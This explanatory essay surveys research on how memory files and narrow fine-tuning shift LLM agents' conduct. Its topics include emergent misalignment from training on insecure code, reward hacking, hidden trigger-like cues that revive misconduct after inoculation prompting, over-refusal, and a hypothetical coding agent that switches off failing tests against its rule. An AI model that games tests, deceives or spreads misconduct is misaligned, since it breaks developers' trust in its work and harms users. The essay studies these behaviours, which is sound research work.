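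Developers give agents memory files partly to help them adapt to their users. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, wrote 105 scenarios in which the file described preferences, such as impatience or concern about cost, that had no bearing on the task. They examined the settings agents chose when using a tool. Across eight models, these notes led to worse settings at rates of 38 to 83 per cent, compared with 5 to 12 per cent for neutral notes. Inside the models, the notes acted in the same direction as explicit instructions. Neither warnings in the prompt nor relevance filters fully solved the problem.

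*DRIFTLENS* (2026) reports a related effect on open-ended advice. Personal details in memory changed models' written reasoning by roughly 0.35 to 0.98 standard deviations, depending on the model. Further training reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it.

A note about one area of life thus affected conduct in another, much as giving in to a drink can weaken a savings plan in Bénabou and Tirole's account. But the notes described users' traits and didn't record any breach by the agent. These studies make it plausible that a recorded breach would affect unrelated tasks, though they didn't test this.

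A run described in *Layered Mutability* (2026) bears on whether a developer can undo such an effect. Researchers edited an agent's description of itself, let it collect 50 memories, and then restored the original description. The agent's behaviour stayed nearly as far from its starting point as before the restoration. The memories from the altered period may have carried the change forward, though one run can't settle that. If the researchers had also cleared the memories, the model would have received the same input as at the start, so any remaining difference could only have been random. A developer can therefore return an agent to its starting state if its weights haven't changed, whereas a drinker can't return to the state she was in before her first drink.

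### A narrow lesson that spreads

Training updates are harder to reverse, and their effects can spread further. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws that the user hadn't requested, and never mentioned the flaws. The model then also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment, with "misaligned" meaning acting against what developers and users intend. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. It was 20 per cent on eight questions that Betley's team had selected and 6 per cent on 48 fixed in advance.

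Betley's team also trained models on the same flawed code, but in these examples the user gave a legitimate reason for requesting it, such as a class on computer security. The broad misconduct largely disappeared on the usual questions.

Researchers have since turned this into a method called inoculation prompting. They add an instruction to the training examples that asks for or permits the bad behaviour, then remove it after training. Tan and colleagues first demonstrated the method with harmless traits, training GPT-4.1 on answers in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training example included an instruction to speak Spanish, the model later answered in English but still often in capitals. In three experiments on emergent misalignment, including the one with flawed code, training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced misconduct once they removed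 the instruction. A similar-looking instruction that didn't mention the bad behaviour had no such effect.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, applied the method to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues published the work in November 2025, and *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) summarises it. Misconduct spread from reward hacking to other situations, but much less when the training prompts stated that hacking was allowed. The experiment extended the evidence to reinforcement learning, where a model produces its own attempts and training strengthens the successful ones. Tan and colleagues had tested only training on ready-made examples.

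### How far permission resembles an excuse

Permission seems to work much like a hard day in the self-reputation model. If anyone would write flawed code for a security class, writing it reveals little about the writer's character.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) gives the idea a mathematical form. For a response y, it defines the contribution of the instruction as

A = log P(y, given the instruction) − log P(y, given a neutral prompt),

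where P is the probability that the model would have produced y before training. Training under the instruction removes A from what the model still has to learn. Suppose a model would write flawed code 1 per cent of the time after an ordinary request and 50 per cent of the time after one that asks for it, and training pushes either figure toward 100. The first probability has to increase a hundredfold, but the second only has to double. In natural logarithms, the instruction accounts for 3.9 of the 4.6 units of change, and leaves 0.7 for the weights to absorb.

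Permission and an excuse both reduce how much an act reveals, but only the excused act breaks the rule. The developer also grants permission in advance, so the model can't invent it afterwards, and no later self has to judge whether it was genuine.

Permission also hides some of the misconduct instead of preventing it. Dubiński and colleagues tested models that behaved well on the usual questions, and some of the misconduct appeared when they added cues that resembled the training examples.

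| Model and training | Misconduct on the usual questions | Misconduct with a cue from training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, recipes of which 20% were poisonous fish dishes | 0% | up to 8.7% on three questions about fishing or the sea |
| GPT-4o, 90% flawed code and 10% ordinary chat | below 0.4% | 25% when the answer had to look like code |
| GPT-4.1, flawed code requested for teaching | near zero | 7.1% when the question mentioned a class |

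In the first two rows, the bad examples were mixed with good ones and came with no excuse. These models resemble Ainslie's drinker, who keeps her rule at home but stops trying to keep it at parties, except that nobody decided where the models would misbehave. The third row is the security class again, where GPT-4o barely showed the effect.

In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues used training data that led GPT-4.1 to identify as Hitler 31 per cent of the time when a question had a certain format. When they added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training, most of the models almost never identified as Hitler without it. When the researchers restored the instruction, the rate rose to nearly 100 per cent. The opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, also brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers. In this respect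 the models differ from a drinker who excuses herself on hard days, since she wouldn't treat an ordinary day as an excuse.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found something similar with an invented word. Adding a cue related to quarantine raised misconduct from 21 to 51 per cent on questions like those in training, and a negated version of the instruction often still triggered the misconduct. So the meaning of an instruction matters during training, as Tan and colleagues' comparison showed, but a later prompt that only resembles it in form can revive the behaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) suggests that this happens when a prompt puts the model in an internal state close to the one it had during training. That closeness predicted the effect better than similarity of wording or meaning did, though the evidence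 is correlational and covers only two behaviours in one family of models.

Training closer to Anthropic's seems to reduce the problem. With the instruction restored, GPT-4.1 misbehaved 21.6 per cent of the time when it had learned from another model's wrong answers to trivia questions, but 11.6 per cent when it had learned from its own.

### Does the model draw a conclusion about character?

Nadaf compares two explanations of why training a model on a narrow task also changes its other behaviour. On the inference account, which is closer to self-reputation, the model uses bad examples as evidence to revise its general picture of the kind of author who produces them. On the accumulation account, the weight changes that help with the narrow task happen to affect other behaviour.

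Nadaf tested both on a model with 14 billion weights. Before training it on bad examples, he compared its internal activity when a prompt described the speaker as reckless with its activity when the prompt described the same speaker as cautious. The difference formed a similar pattern across four unrelated subjects. Blocking this pattern throughout training reduced misconduct from 27.7 per cent to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size changed nothing. Adding the pattern to a copy that had not been trained on bad examples produced misconduct in up to 45.4 per cent of answers. Spreading a fixed number of bad examples over four subjects also increased misconduct, as one would expect if varied examples are better evidence about character.

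These results favour the inference account, but not its strongest version, which predicted a feature of the model's geometry that Nadaf looked for and didn't find. Blocking the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour. In Nadaf's own training runs, the excuse that the code was for teaching didn't reduce misaligned answers. Models trained on flawed code gave them 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 per cent for models trained on the version for teaching.

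*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that bad training also damages a model's ability to keep different characters apart. If so, some misconduct comes from the loss of that ability rather than from a new view of the assistant's character.

According to *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026), models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports behaved harmfully and described themselves as misaligned. Other narrowly trained models behaved harmfully without a matching change in how they described themselves. In Bénabou and Tirole's theory, a person's conduct changes because their beliefs about themselves change. If a model's statements are any guide to what it represents about itself, its conduct can change without a change in self-belief.

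### Fixed limits and judgement

Developers must decide when a model should follow a bright line and when to weigh the circumstances. Anthropic acknowledges that bright lines can make a model's conduct more predictable, transparent and testable. It uses them, under the name "hard constraints", for a few high-stakes behaviours, but warns that people can apply such rules badly in situations nobody foresaw. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic relies on judgement for most other matters and compares Claude to an experienced professional trusted to work without a checklist.

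OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes as a formal framework for model behaviour. Some of its rules are fixed, and others are defaults that users and the businesses that build on OpenAI's models can change.

Both companies thus combine fixed limits with more flexible guidance. They set the limits so that outsiders can predict and check a model's conduct, whereas Ainslie's drinker needs a bright line because she can't trust her later selves to judge an exception fairly. In both cases, a fixed limit guards against excuses. If a model may deceive someone for a good enough reason, staff who catch it doing so have to argue about the reason, and a capable model can usually supply one. With a fixed limit, they only have to establish what it did.

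A fixed limit can also produce something like a compulsive rule, as when a model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a forbidden one. Only the behavior is similar, since the compulsive woman is afraid of looking weak to herself, while the model may just have learned to refuse too many kinds of requests.

### A breach in the file

Suppose a coding agent works on the same project every night under a rule never to switch off a failing test. The test server is broken on one night in ten, and on those nights both sound and unsound agents switch off a test 60 per cent of the time. On other nights, a sound agent does so 1 per cent of the time and an unsound agent 40 per cent of the time. The developer is 90 per cent confident that the agent is sound, and then the agent breaks the rule.

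| What the developer finds in the file | Confidence that the agent is sound |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because someone has reset it | 90% |
| The breach alone | 60% |
| The breach, and proof that the server was broken | 90% |
| The breach, and proof that the server was working | 18% |
| A note that the agent breaks rules, which the developer takes as proof | 0% |

If the developer resets the file, they end up as confident in the agent as if the breach had a valid excuse, even if the server was working. Treating the breach as proof of bad character makes them trust the agent too little, because sound agents commit 60 per cent of the breaches in this example. Recording the reason lets the developer judge the agent most accurately, but only if something other than the agent confirms it. If, after every breach, the agent writes that the server was broken, the note adds no information, and the developer's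 confidence that the agent is sound stays at 60 per cent.

The file may also change what the agent does next. Suppose, for illustration, that a sound agent switches off tests on 1 per cent of ordinary nights, but on 10 per cent after reading about an unexplained breach. In a month with 27 ordinary nights, the average number of breaches rises from about 0.3 to 2.7. If the agent also reads the reason for the breach and the rate rises only to 2 per cent, the average is about 0.5. A general note about bad character could be worse than either record, since Dabas and colleagues found that traits in memory act much like instructions. Such a note could also make the agent so cautious that it refuses to remove an obsolete test when the developer asks.

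The best record for judging an agent may not be the best one for the agent to read. A developer can keep a full log that later runs never see and give those runs only a practical note, such as a reminder to ask before switching off a test when the server is down. A drinker can't separate her records this way. The software can also log each act as it happens, which avoids the problem with Bénabou and Tirole's journal, where the person who has just lapsed has to write the entry. But if the developer trains the agent on its past episodes, resetting the record won't undo the changes to its weights.

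An experimenter could use the same agent to run the missing experiment on deterrence, telling some runs that later runs will read about what they do tonight and others that the software will delete the record. Both groups would need to believe that the developers will see a full log, so that fear of the developers couldn't explain any difference between them. If the first group switched off fewer tests, the experimenter would have to check whether it did so to influence what later runs conclude about the agent, or only to avoid setting them a bad example.
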